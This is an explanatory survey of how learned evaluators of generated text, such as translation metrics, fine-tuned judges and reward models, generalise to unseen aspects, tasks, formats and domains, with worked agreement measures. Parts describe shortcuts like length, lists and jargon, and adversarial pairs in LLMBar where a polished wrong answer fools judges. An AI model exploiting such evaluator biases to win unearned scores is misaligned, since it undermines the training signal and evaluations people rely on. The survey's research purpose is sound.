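# How well learned evaluators of generated text generalise to new tasks and withstand adversarial inputs

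## What learned evaluators are and what it means for one to generalise

A learned evaluator is a model that scores or compares text written by other models, using judgement it acquired in training. Developers use such evaluators to rank translation systems, grade chatbot answers, screen replies for harm, and provide the training signal for other models. In each case the evaluator stands in for a human reader. It may agree closely with people on the kind of text it learned from, but researchers have to test separately whether that agreement holds when the task or subject changes, or under attempts to cheat the evaluator.

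People use models to evaluate text because they are faster and cheaper than human evaluators. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) still call human evaluation the most reliable way to assess translation, but new translation models now appear every month and nobody can run a human study for each. WMT, the annual machine translation conference whose competitions set the field's standards, uses both automatic scores and human evaluation. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used automatic scores for 30 language pairs, and a human evaluation later replaced it.

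Automatic scoring is older than learned evaluators. BLEU, for decades the usual score in translation, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains that BLEU matches strings by a fixed procedure and is not trained on human scores. A good translation that is worded differently from the reference therefore scores low.

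### Four kinds of evaluator

A trained metric is a pre-trained language model fine-tuned to output a quality score. COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) built for translation, is the best known. UniEval scores summaries and dialogue, with a separate score for each aspect of quality, such as fluency or factual consistency.

MetricX-25, Google's current metric, scores a translation with a single number. Its input is the source text, the translation, the names of the two languages, a tag for the type of score wanted, and a human reference translation if one exists. Juraska and colleagues made it from Gemma 3, an open language model, by replacing the part that writes text with a layer that produces a score. They trained it on two kinds of human ratings from WMT: marks from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts, and error counts by professional translators, with a minor error generally worth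 one point and a major error five. Some gross failures, such as a fluent sentence unrelated to the source, are rare in those ratings, so the team added synthetic examples of them.

A fine-tuned judge is a language model trained further on examples of judgements, and it usually still answers in words. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, trained one that takes four inputs: an instruction, the response to be marked, a rubric describing each mark from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserves a 5. It writes a paragraph of feedback and then gives the mark. To make the training data, the team wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions per rubric and, for each instruction, one response for every mark, which makes 100,000 examples. No person graded the responses. When GPT-4 was asked for a response worth 2, whatever it wrote was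 labelled a 2, so the judge learned GPT-4's idea of a poor answer.

Kim and colleagues wanted to replace the prompted judge, a general language model that is told in its prompt how to evaluate but has not been trained for that job. It can take any input that fits in the prompt and produce whatever output the user requests, and the user can quickly change the criteria. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, uses a prompted judge with a rubric as its primary metric, after checking it against WMT's human scores in eight translation directions. Kim and colleagues objected to the price (over $2,000 for GPT-4 to mark one modest comparison of models) and to the owner's freedom to change the model without notice. A more important drawback for generalisation is that the makers of closed models do not publish their training data, as Zouhar, Ding and colleagues point out in *Fine-Tuned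 Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024). An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a test is new to such a judge.

What makes an evaluator a reward model is its use: its scores train another model. In the common form, a query and a response go in and a single number comes out, and the training data are people's choices between two responses to the same query. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If the two responses score s₁ and s₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

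P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 95. Training adjusts the scores so that the responses people chose tend to score higher. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response to one query would not change these probabilities, and a score of 7 on one query need not mean the same as a 7 on another.

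Evaluators also differ in format. Pointwise evaluators, such as MetricX-25 and Prometheus, score one text at a time, while pairwise evaluators pick the better of two. Kim and colleagues consider pointwise judging harder, because there is no second answer to compare against, but more practical, because the user does not have to find one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pairwise format dominates among language-model judges. Pairwise verdicts are only relative, so the winner may still be bad. Reward models commonly combine the two formats by learning from pairs and then scoring texts one at a time.

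### Measuring agreement

Meta-evaluation measures an evaluator by its agreement with human labels or known right answers. Suppose people and an evaluator have both scored five summaries, A to E, of the same article, and summary E is long and padded.

| Summary | Human score | Evaluator's score | Human rank | Evaluator's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
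| C | 3 | 0.40 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 0.30 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 0.60 | 5 | 3 |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Five summaries make ten pairs, and a pair is concordant if people and the evaluator put it in the same order, and discordant otherwise. Here A–B is discordant because people put A above B and the evaluator reverses them. C–E and D–E are also discordant because the evaluator ranks E, the padded summary, above C and D, which people ranked higher. The other seven pairs are concordant. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. A tau of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is the level expected by chance, and −1 is a fully reversed order. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 7 out of 10.

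Spearman's correlation uses the ranks. The differences between the two ranks are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 8, and the formula 1 − 6 × 8 / (5 × 24) gives 0.6. The same five scores give 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the measure, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which measure each used.

Ties between human scores complicate this. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that 53 per cent of the translation pairs in WMT's 2022 English–German data had equal human scores, mostly because both translations were free of errors. They constructed an example with six translations, four of them flawless. One metric reproduced all the ties and got only one of the 15 pairs wrong. A second metric gave every translation a different score and so got six pairs wrong, yet it scored a perfect 1.0 on three versions of tau that WMT had used. They propose a pairwise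 accuracy that counts a correctly predicted tie as correct, which gives the two metrics 0.93 and 0.60.

How well an evaluator performs also depends on whether it is judged on single texts or whole systems. Averaging scores over hundreds of texts cancels much of the error, so an evaluator can rank systems well and still score individual texts poorly. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models were strong at ranking systems, while established metrics with access to a reference translation did better on single segments.

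Many pairwise judges favour whichever answer comes first (or second) in the prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore present every pair in both orders and count the judge as correct only if it picks the right answer both times. A judge that always picks the first answer scores about 50 per cent on an ordinary test but 0 on this one, and random guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. Before any training as judges, the three language models that Singh and colleagues used scored between 28 and 41 per cent on pairs of answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems, which is above chance on this test but would be below chance on an ordinary one.

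When an evaluator has to accept or reject each output, its accuracy can hide how often it accepts bad ones. If 90 out of 100 outputs are good, an evaluator that accepts everything is 90 per cent accurate, but its false positive rate, the share of bad outputs that it accepts, is 100 per cent. In safety judging, however, "positive" means "harmful", so the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the evaluator flags.

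### Ways an input can be new

Each of these numbers describes an evaluator on one set of texts. Distribution shift is a difference between the data an evaluator was trained or validated on and the data it is used on. An evaluator generalises to the extent that its agreement persists under such a shift.

The material an evaluator is given can differ from its training in task, in the aspect being judged or in format. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) changed the task by giving multi-turn conversations to judges trained on single answers. They changed the aspect by asking judges of general quality to look only for toxicity. The format changes when a judge that learned to choose between two answers has to score a single answer.

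When an evaluator is applied to a new subject domain, the task stays the same but the text is about something different. Zouhar and colleagues applied translation metrics to biomedical abstracts, although the metrics' training ratings came largely from news and similar material. To check how different the abstracts were, they measured vocabulary overlap with WMT's domains. The average was 0.44, compared with 0.49 to 0.58 for the news, shopping, social media and conversation texts that WMT already used.

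Singh and colleagues separate the effects of new questions and new generating systems, which usually arrive together. They tested judges on questions absent from training, answered by the same models that produced the training answers. They also trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones.

Test rubrics can also be new to different degrees. Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus on 50 rubrics it had never seen, but they produced those rubrics by the same procedure as the training rubrics. Success on them is evidence that Prometheus can handle new wording and new criteria in a familiar style, but weaker evidence that it can handle a rubric that a hospital or a court might write.

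A lower score on new material does not necessarily mean that an evaluator has failed to generalise, since the material may be harder for any evaluator. Singh and colleagues guarded against this by using the same questions for old and new models. Zouhar and colleagues could not keep the texts the same, so they measured how far each metric beat BLEU and similar string-matching scores. They assumed that these scores favour no particular domain because they involve no training.

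All of these shifts are natural, meaning that nobody altered a text to test the evaluator. A perturbation test alters a text in a known way and checks whether the score changes as it should. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to be wordier or more full of jargon, and kept everything else as constant as they could. Adversarial input is text that someone chooses or builds to get a score it does not deserve. Huang and colleagues used a test collection called LLMBar, part of which pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one that is more fluent or longer. Accuracy on a fair sample of natural inputs estimates how often the evaluator will err in that kind of use, whereas accuracy on adversarial pairs is measured on cases selected to be hard and gives little information about how common such cases are.

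Ordinary and adversarial inputs are not always easy to tell apart. The WMT25 organisers warn that some systems in their ranking had been tuned on the same metrics used to rank them. Nobody wrote the translations to deceive the metrics, but they were no longer a neutral sample.

### Shortcuts

Many failures under shift come from shortcuts, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training data was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned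 to use position instead of shape. In an evaluator of text, a shortcut relies on a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the quality the label stands for.

Length is the simplest example. Suppose the longer answer is better in 90 per cent of the training pairs. One evaluator judges content and is wrong on 10 per cent of pairs, whatever their length. Another always picks the longer answer. Evaluators are usually tested on a random part of the data set aside before training. The longer answer is better in 90 per cent of those pairs too, so both evaluators score 90 per cent. A larger test set from the same source would only measure that score more precisely. On pairs of equal length, the first evaluator still scores 90 per cent, but the second can only guess and scores 50. If the shorter answer is always better, the second scores zero. An evaluator that relies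 on length would also make the mistake in the table above, where the padded summary E overtook C and D.

Real preference data are less lopsided, but they still favour certain surface features, and an evaluator can rely a little on each. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are systematically over-represented among those annotators chose. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of two responses used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as possible sources of bias.

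Removing such features may not solve the problem, because longer answers are often better when they contain more. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which two methods of removing the length signal lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a more sensible target, that wordiness alone should never make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent the bias by keeping answer length even across the five scores in their training data.

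To detect a shortcut, a tester needs cases where the surface feature favours the worse response. These can come from ordinary data. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set drawn, without any rewriting, from a collection of about 140,000 human preferences to cover cases where people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response.

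## Tests on aspects and tasks held out of training

A direct way to test whether an evaluator has learned anything general is to test it on an aspect or task left out of its training. A developer might train an evaluator on fluency and coherence and test it on relevance, or train it on summaries and test it on dialogue. The developer chose the training data and so knows what the evaluator has seen. Deciding what counts as new is difficult, because two aspects can have different names but nearly the same content. Researchers have drawn the line between "seen" and "unseen" in very different places.

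### UniEval: one question for each aspect

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, built UniEval by turning every aspect into a yes/no question. For coherence the question is "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The model, a version of Google's open language model T5, reads the question, the summary and the document. The score comes from the probabilities it assigns to two possible answers:

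score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the 0.2 left for all other words isn't counted. A user can try UniEval on a new aspect just by writing a new question.

Zhong and colleagues used no human ratings in training. They took human-written reference summaries as good examples and damaged them by rule to get bad ones. For an incoherent summary they replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary, and for an irrelevant one they replaced several. For factual inconsistency they swapped names, changed numbers or replaced words with their antonyms. For poor fluency they repeated, deleted or shuffled a random stretch of words. They made 30,000 examples for each aspect, half of them damaged. The team admits that some labels are wrong, because a sentence can lose an unimportant phrase and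 still read well.

Before this stage, the model was trained on about 185,000 yes/no questions from other tasks, such as whether one statement follows from another or whether a sentence is grammatical. It was then trained on the aspects in sequence, with a fifth of the earlier data mixed in to preserve its earlier training.

Zhong and colleagues also trained versions of UniEval on one aspect each to study transfer between aspects. They tested these versions on all four aspects of SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The table gives the Spearman correlations between their scores and the human ratings.

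| Trained on | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.546 | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| Consistency | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| Fluency | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Relevance | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.463 |

The version trained on consistency alone reaches only 0.176 on coherence. Its bad examples had a wrong name or number inside otherwise well-ordered text, so nothing in its training depended on how the sentences fit together. The version trained on relevance reaches 0.543 on coherence, practically level with the version trained on coherence itself. But the developers made the bad examples for these two aspects in almost the same way, by swapping in sentences from a similar summary, so the relevance version was in effect trained on coherence too. Its scores match human ratings better on coherence than on relevance. Transfer to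 a new aspect seems to depend at least as much on how the developers made the bad examples as on what the aspects mean.

Results on dialogue were equally uneven. A version trained only on groundedness (whether a reply uses a given fact) scored 0.511 on that aspect and 0.117 on coherence.

Zhong and colleagues trained the full UniEval for dialogue on four aspects: naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. They then tested it on a fifth, understandability, by asking, "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" Its answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.468 with human ratings of understandability on Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations based on supplied facts. The best score from USR, an earlier dialogue metric, was 0.327. UniEval's result was not far below the 0.514 it reached on naturalness, one of the aspects in its training.

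However, only the question was new. The dialogue training examples that Zhong and colleagues made came from Topical-Chat conversations too, and the garbled replies they used as bad examples of naturalness are also hard to understand. The model's scores may reflect the new question, or they may still reflect how garbled the text is. One could test this by asking the model the old naturalness question and checking whether its answers predict the understandability ratings just as well.

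UniEval was also tested on a new task, data-to-text generation, in which a system turns a record, here the details of a San Francisco restaurant or hotel, into a sentence. The version of UniEval trained on summaries had an average correlation of 0.282 on this task, against 0.263 for BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability that a language model assigns to it. A model trained only on the general yes/no questions, and not on evaluation, averaged 0.255. Training on summaries raised its correlation on informativeness from about 0.18 to 0.24 and left its correlation on naturalness unchanged. So some skill carried over from summaries, but the model had reached most of the 0.282 before that training.

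### The same evaluator on other conversations

A year later, in *X-EVAL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran UniEval on FED, a collection of dialogues that people had rated on eighteen aspects, some for single replies and some for whole conversations. UniEval did far worse. The paper reports an average correlation of 0.030 for six whole-conversation aspects that UniEval had not been trained on, but the six figures it lists average 0.007. On understandability, where UniEval had earlier reached 0.468, the correlation was −0.024.

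DynaEval, an older metric that models the structure of a conversation, averaged 0.416 on the same six aspects, so the ratings themselves do not explain the poor result.

Liu and colleagues suspect that UniEval overfitted to single replies and could not evaluate whole conversations well. Length probably matters, since UniEval's average on five aspects was higher for single replies, at 0.215, than for whole conversations. But on understandability it reached only 0.082 for single replies too, so length cannot explain most of the fall from 0.468. The change of dataset is a more likely cause, because both the conversations and the question in FED were new to UniEval.

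The meaning of "understandability" may also have changed. Zhong and colleagues define it as whether the response is understandable, while Liu and colleagues define it in *X-EVAL* as the system's ability to interpret what the user says and reply accordingly. A clear reply can still miss the user's point, so an evaluator that scores clarity need not agree with raters who judged comprehension. It isn't certain that the raters used the newer definition. Elsewhere, *X-EVAL* turns scores into sentences, and there a low score for understandability means that the response is hard to understand, which is the older sense.

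Conversely, an "unseen" aspect can be an old one with a new name. UniEval's best result on FED was 0.435 for the interestingness of single replies, followed by 0.381 for specificity. Its training included neither name, but it did include "engagingness", which Zhong and colleagues explain they had renamed from "interesting" in the original ratings. Their bad examples of engagingness were bland replies from a small model that was given only one sentence of the conversation. An evaluator trained on such examples should be able to detect dull, generic replies, whether the aspect is called engagingness, interestingness or specificity.

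Liu and colleagues may also have used a weaker version of UniEval on FED, which would account for a little of the gap. Their UniEval figures on Topical-Chat match the version that learned all aspects at once, which averaged 0.535 there. The 0.468 on understandability came from the version that learned them one by one, which averaged 0.577.

### X-Eval: definitions and related aspects

Liu and colleagues built X-Eval to better evaluate text on aspects that users define. They started from the 780-million-parameter version of Flan-T5, a T5 model that Google had trained to follow instructions. They trained it on 14 aspects and tested it on 13 others.

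In the first stage of training, the model learns to follow evaluation instructions, each of which defines the aspect being evaluated. The same human ratings are used for four kinds of task: scoring a text, choosing the better of two, ranking three and answering a yes/no question.

The second stage uses the fact that aspects are often related. An unnatural reply, for example, is usually not engaging either. Liu and colleagues added the correct ratings of the text's other aspects to each training input as plain sentences, such as a statement that the text is consistent with its source. When X-Eval scores a new aspect, it has no such ratings and must produce its own. A separate model compares the definition of the new aspect with those of the other aspects and picks the closest. X-Eval answers the yes/no question for that aspect, adds the answer to the input as a sentence, and then scores the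 new aspect with the same formula as UniEval.

The table shows average Spearman correlations on the unseen aspects of FED. The GPT-4 row is a prompted judge that received the same definitions.

| Evaluator | Whole conversations | Single replies |
|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Flan-T5, no further training | 0.395 | 0.247 |
| X-Eval, first stage only | 0.445 | 0.342 |
| X-Eval | 0.485 | 0.398 |
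| GPT-4, prompted | 0.573 | 0.455 |

X-Eval comes fairly close to GPT-4, but much of its performance comes from its base model, Flan-T5. On whole conversations, Flan-T5 reaches a correlation of 0.395 without X-Eval's training, and the two training stages together add 0.090. On single replies, they add 0.151. The gain also varies across aspects. Training lowered the correlation on flexibility, a system's ability to adapt to the user, from 0.424 to 0.324.

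Liu and colleagues also trained a version that, like UniEval, answered yes/no questions without definitions. It averaged 0.399 on whole conversations, so the question format alone cannot explain UniEval's near-zero result. The broader training data or the better base model must have made much of the difference.

On single replies, X-Eval averaged 0.398 when it used the most closely related aspect, 0.381 when it used one picked at random, and 0.342 without the second stage. Most of the benefit on these replies therefore seems to come from training with other ratings in the input rather than from choosing a closely related aspect.

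The count of 13 unseen aspects is generous, because Liu and colleagues count an aspect twice when the same name occurs in two tasks. Understandability is counted for both single replies and whole conversations, and informativeness for both conversations and data-to-text. Naturalness in data-to-text also counts as unseen, although naturalness in dialogue was in the training data. That leaves ten new names, including interestingness. Counting an aspect again in a new setting is defensible, since UniEval's understandability result failed to carry over from one set of dialogues to another, but it doesn't test whether an evaluator can handle a new idea of quality.

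### Training on many tasks

If an evaluator transfers best to aspects that resemble its training, training it on many tasks could help, because more new tasks would resemble one it has seen. Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, tried this at Google with FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter judge. They collected 5.3 million human judgements from earlier research, covering 102 tasks from translation quality to finding bugs in code, and put them into one text format with written instructions. They reserved another 53 tasks for testing, from 12 benchmarks, 11 of which were held out of training. FLAMe and its variants beat every prompted commercial judge in the comparison, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 8 of the 12 benchmarks.

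Vu and colleagues define a "task" as one set of instructions applied to one dataset. Judging the helpfulness and the correctness of the same answers makes two tasks, as does judging the same quality in two datasets. A held-out task may therefore involve a familiar kind of judgement on new texts. The team chose the training mixture for one variant of FLAMe by measuring how each dataset affected results on parts of RewardBench, a well-known test of reward models. That variant scored 87.0 per cent on RewardBench, slightly above the ordinary FLAMe's 86.0, but the test was no longer entirely independent.

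A single held-out test set may happen to be an easy one, so *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) rotates which data source it holds out. Its system combines several prompted judges and uses small trained models to predict which of them to trust on a given text. To test how well the system judges the relevance of answers based on retrieved documents, the paper used three data sources and left each out of training in turn. The system beat every individual judge and every fixed panel all three times. After a similar test on summaries, the paper concludes that transfer depends on both the variety of the training data and the domain left out.

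*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) followed the first Prometheus with a judge that can both score single answers and compare two. On a test set made by the same procedure as the training data, the larger Prometheus 2 model had a Pearson correlation (which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks) of 0.898 with GPT-4. On FLASK, which counts as unseen because it comes from another source, its correlation with human scores was 0.555. FLASK has 2,000 answers and 12 rubrics.

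Both the test material and the source of the labels change between those figures. On FLASK, the correlation with a later version of GPT-4 was 0.659. About 0.24 of the fall therefore came with the new material, while a GPT-4 model still supplied the labels, and a further 0.10 came from replacing GPT-4 with people. Training still helped on FLASK, though less than on the in-domain test. Compared with the untrained base model, Mixtral, it raised the correlation by 0.225 on the in-domain test, from 0.673, and the correlation with people on FLASK by 0.135, from 0.420.

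A larger model does not guarantee such a gain. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) also tests fine-tuned judges on FLASK, in English, Spanish and Basque, and reports that fine-tuning made a 70-billion-parameter judge worse. The choice of training language also affected results on FLASK quite differently from results on familiar data, so a developer who chose the language by testing on familiar data could have been misled.

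In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) combined broad data with a technique from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. They added new examples to public collections of judgements and preferences. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, wrote several reasoned judgements for each item, and the team kept only those that reached the known correct verdict. An extra term in the training objective rewards the judge for making the correct verdict clearly more probable than the wrong one.

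The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 72.11 across four benchmarks, compared with 57.27 for its base model. Without the extra term it averaged 69.90, so the data account for most of the improvement. Two thirds of the improvement came from JudgeBench, where the score rose from 23.23 to 63.06. JudgeBench asks which of two answers to a factual, mathematical or coding question is right, and the training data included many judgements of this kind on other exam questions. The 32-billion-parameter version improved on its base model's average only from 70.85 to 73.32, and it scored slightly lower than its base model on two of the four benchmarks.

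Zhang and colleagues did not deliberately hold out any task. The benchmarks are separate collections, and in the one they built, the correct answer is the majority verdict of three language models. Their most direct test of flexibility added a passage to the instructions telling the judge that users prefer more detail when both answers are correct. With this passage added, a rival judge, RISE-32B, lost 10.67 points on the harder chat questions in RewardBench, while CompassJudger-2 was less sensitive.

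### New formats and reinforcement learning

A change of format is in one respect a stricter test, because the form of the question can change while the aspect stays the same. Kim and colleagues found that training a model in one format can worsen its performance in another. With prompting alone, Mixtral averaged 74.56 per cent on three benchmarks that require a judge to pick the better of two answers. After training only to mark single answers, it averaged 64.40 per cent, and on one benchmark it fell from 71.42 to 53.14, close to guessing. The smaller Mistral model had no such loss on average.

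Training Mixtral on both formats together only restored its average, to 75.29. Training one copy of the model on each format and then merging the two, roughly by averaging their parameters, gave 79.15. Merging two copies of the smaller model trained on the same format did not help, so the benefit came from combining formats. However, the merged model has seen both formats in training. Kim and colleagues warn that a judge trained in one or two formats loses the flexibility to work in others, such as a checklist or a ranking of five answers.

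In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning avoids the problem. Their judges evaluate images, so the evidence applies to text only by analogy, but the comparison is unusually well controlled. They trained two judges from the same base model on the same six datasets. In all six, the task was to judge one image at a time, for example whether it matches a description or is unsafe.

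One judge was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate the correct labels. The other, MT-RL-Judge, was trained by reinforcement learning. For each image, it generated several responses, all containing its reasoning and a verdict. Responses were rewarded for a correct verdict and for following the required format, and training favoured those that scored above the average for that image.

The test was MJ-Bench, in which the judge chooses the better of two images. The training data had included both kinds of question, matching and safety, so only the format was unseen. The figures are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to each possible verdict.

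| Judge | Matching a description | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted | 59.41 | 73.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.82 | 49.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.59 | 82.23 |

After supervised training, the judge did worse than the untrained model on both questions, and no better than guessing on safety. This fits Huang and colleagues' 2024 description of fine-tuned judges as task-specific classifiers. A test in the training format would not have revealed the problem. On single images from UnsafeBench, one of the training datasets, the supervised judge scored 89.49, higher than the reinforcement-trained judge's 85.22.

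Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the judge learn the underlying criteria. That may be right for safety, where the judge gained nine points over the base model, but on matching it gained barely one point. It also differs from the supervised judge in more than the training method, since only the reinforcement-trained judge learned to write out its reasoning before the verdict. Testing a supervised judge that also learned to reason first would show whether the training method or the reasoning made the difference.

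### From science to medicine

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the task and format fixed but changed the subject matter. Their judge reads a question, an answer and one criterion from a rubric, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. They left a small language model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations, using labels from GPT-4o. When the researchers checked 100 answers from a related dataset, they agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9 per cent of the criteria, weighted by importance.

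A judge trained on science rubrics reached a macro-F1 of 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a judge trained on medicine. On science rubrics, the medicine-trained judge reached 0.702 and the science-trained judge 0.754. Changing the subject therefore lowered macro-F1 by 0.05 to 0.06, much less than the supervised image judge's drop when the format changed. The science-trained judge's total scores for each medical answer correlated better with GPT-4o's (0.789 against 0.620), although the medicine-trained judge was right about more of the individual criteria. The "unseen" rubrics in this experiment were new only in subject, since the form of the question and the labeller were the same as in training.

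Xie and colleagues also compared ways of getting a judgement from the same model. Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which is mathematically the same as UniEval's formula, gave a macro-F1 of 0.449 on science answers, while the classifier on the activations reached 0.835. The model evidently contained information about quality that its answers did not express. A poor result on an unseen task can therefore come from how the judgement is extracted, even when the model contains the necessary information.

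When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other language models and left the classifier unchanged, its macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741, a larger drop than either change of subject had caused.

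## Cross-tests of released judges on each other's benchmarks

In the held-out tests above, the developers usually chose both the training data and the material to leave out. In a cross-test, researchers run judges released by different teams on the tests built for each other's judges. The results apply to the judges that people download. However, these judges differ in many ways, including base model, size, training labels and format, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find.

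Huang and colleagues cross-tested four judges from 2023. JudgeLM was trained to compare two answers using verdicts from GPT-4, and PandaLM was trained to do the same using verdicts from GPT-3.5. Prometheus was trained to score single answers, and Auto-J was trained to do both. The first three columns of the table give the percentage of pairs judged correctly, and the last gives the Pearson correlation with the scores in Prometheus's test.

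| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.39 | 68.17 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.44 | 68.97 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.79 | 72.17 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.58 | 29.03 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus-13B, marking each answer separately | 54.24 | 45.25 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.57 | 64.36 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
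| GPT-4, prompted | 84.24 | 75.78 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that each judge had overfitted to its own evaluation format and lost the ability to generalise. Their figures support the claim of overfitting to format better than the claim of lost generalisation, because the judges transferred fairly well within the pairwise format. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM. Auto-J is nearly twice PandaLM's size, which may explain its lead, but PandaLM clearly gained little from being tested on its own benchmark. The weakest transfer between pairwise tests was PandaLM's 66.44 on JudgeLM's test, 16 points behind JudgeLM.

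The judges did much worse when a test's format differed from the one they were trained on. On Prometheus's test, the two judges trained only on pairs had correlations of about 0.4, while Auto-J, which had also learned to mark single answers, reached 0.614. In the other direction, Prometheus scored 24.58 per cent on JudgeLM's pairs. Because the answers can tie, each pair has three possible verdicts, and a random guess would be right about a third of the time. The lower score suggests that Prometheus often failed to produce a usable verdict. Similarly, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) report in *JudgeLM* that the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, JudgeLM's base model, could not output a pair of scores for 77 per cent of the questions before it was trained as a judge.

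When Huang and colleagues had Prometheus score each answer separately and compared the two scores, its accuracy rose to 54.24. With the same method, it reached 47.8 on Auto-J's test, better than JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were both trained on pairs of answers. Prometheus could still tell better answers from worse ones when it used the format it was trained on.

Prometheus's score of 0.864 on its own test mainly measures how well it imitated an earlier version of GPT-4, which had supplied the labels. Huang and colleagues compared it with a later version of GPT-4, which scored lower.

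### Conversations, misleading answers and single aspects

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on MT-Bench, a collection of multi-turn conversations that none of the four teams had built. The four judges were right 48.7 to 55.2 per cent of the time, compared with 66.9 per cent for GPT-4. JudgeLM did worst, trailing GPT-4 by 18 points, compared with 8 on PandaLM's single-turn test. Prometheus came second of the four with 53.2 per cent, so the format a judge had learned mattered less here than the move to conversations.

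LLMBar has five sets. The Natural set contains ordinary pairs of answers, while in the other four the wrong answer looks better than the right one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Set | GPT-4, prompted | DeBERTa classifier | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 93.5 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Neighbor | 64.2 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 |
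| GPTInst | 76.6 | 42.4 | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 |
| GPTOut | 76.6 | 55.3 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 |
| Manual | 75.0 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 |

Random guessing between two answers would score 50 per cent. Unless a large share of the verdicts were ties, scores of 16.5 to 23.1 per cent on Neighbor mean that the judges usually preferred the wrong answer, as an evaluator relying on a shortcut would. But the fine-tuned judges were also far behind GPT-4 on the Natural set, which was not designed to mislead them, so some of their difficulty with LLMBar comes from the questions themselves.

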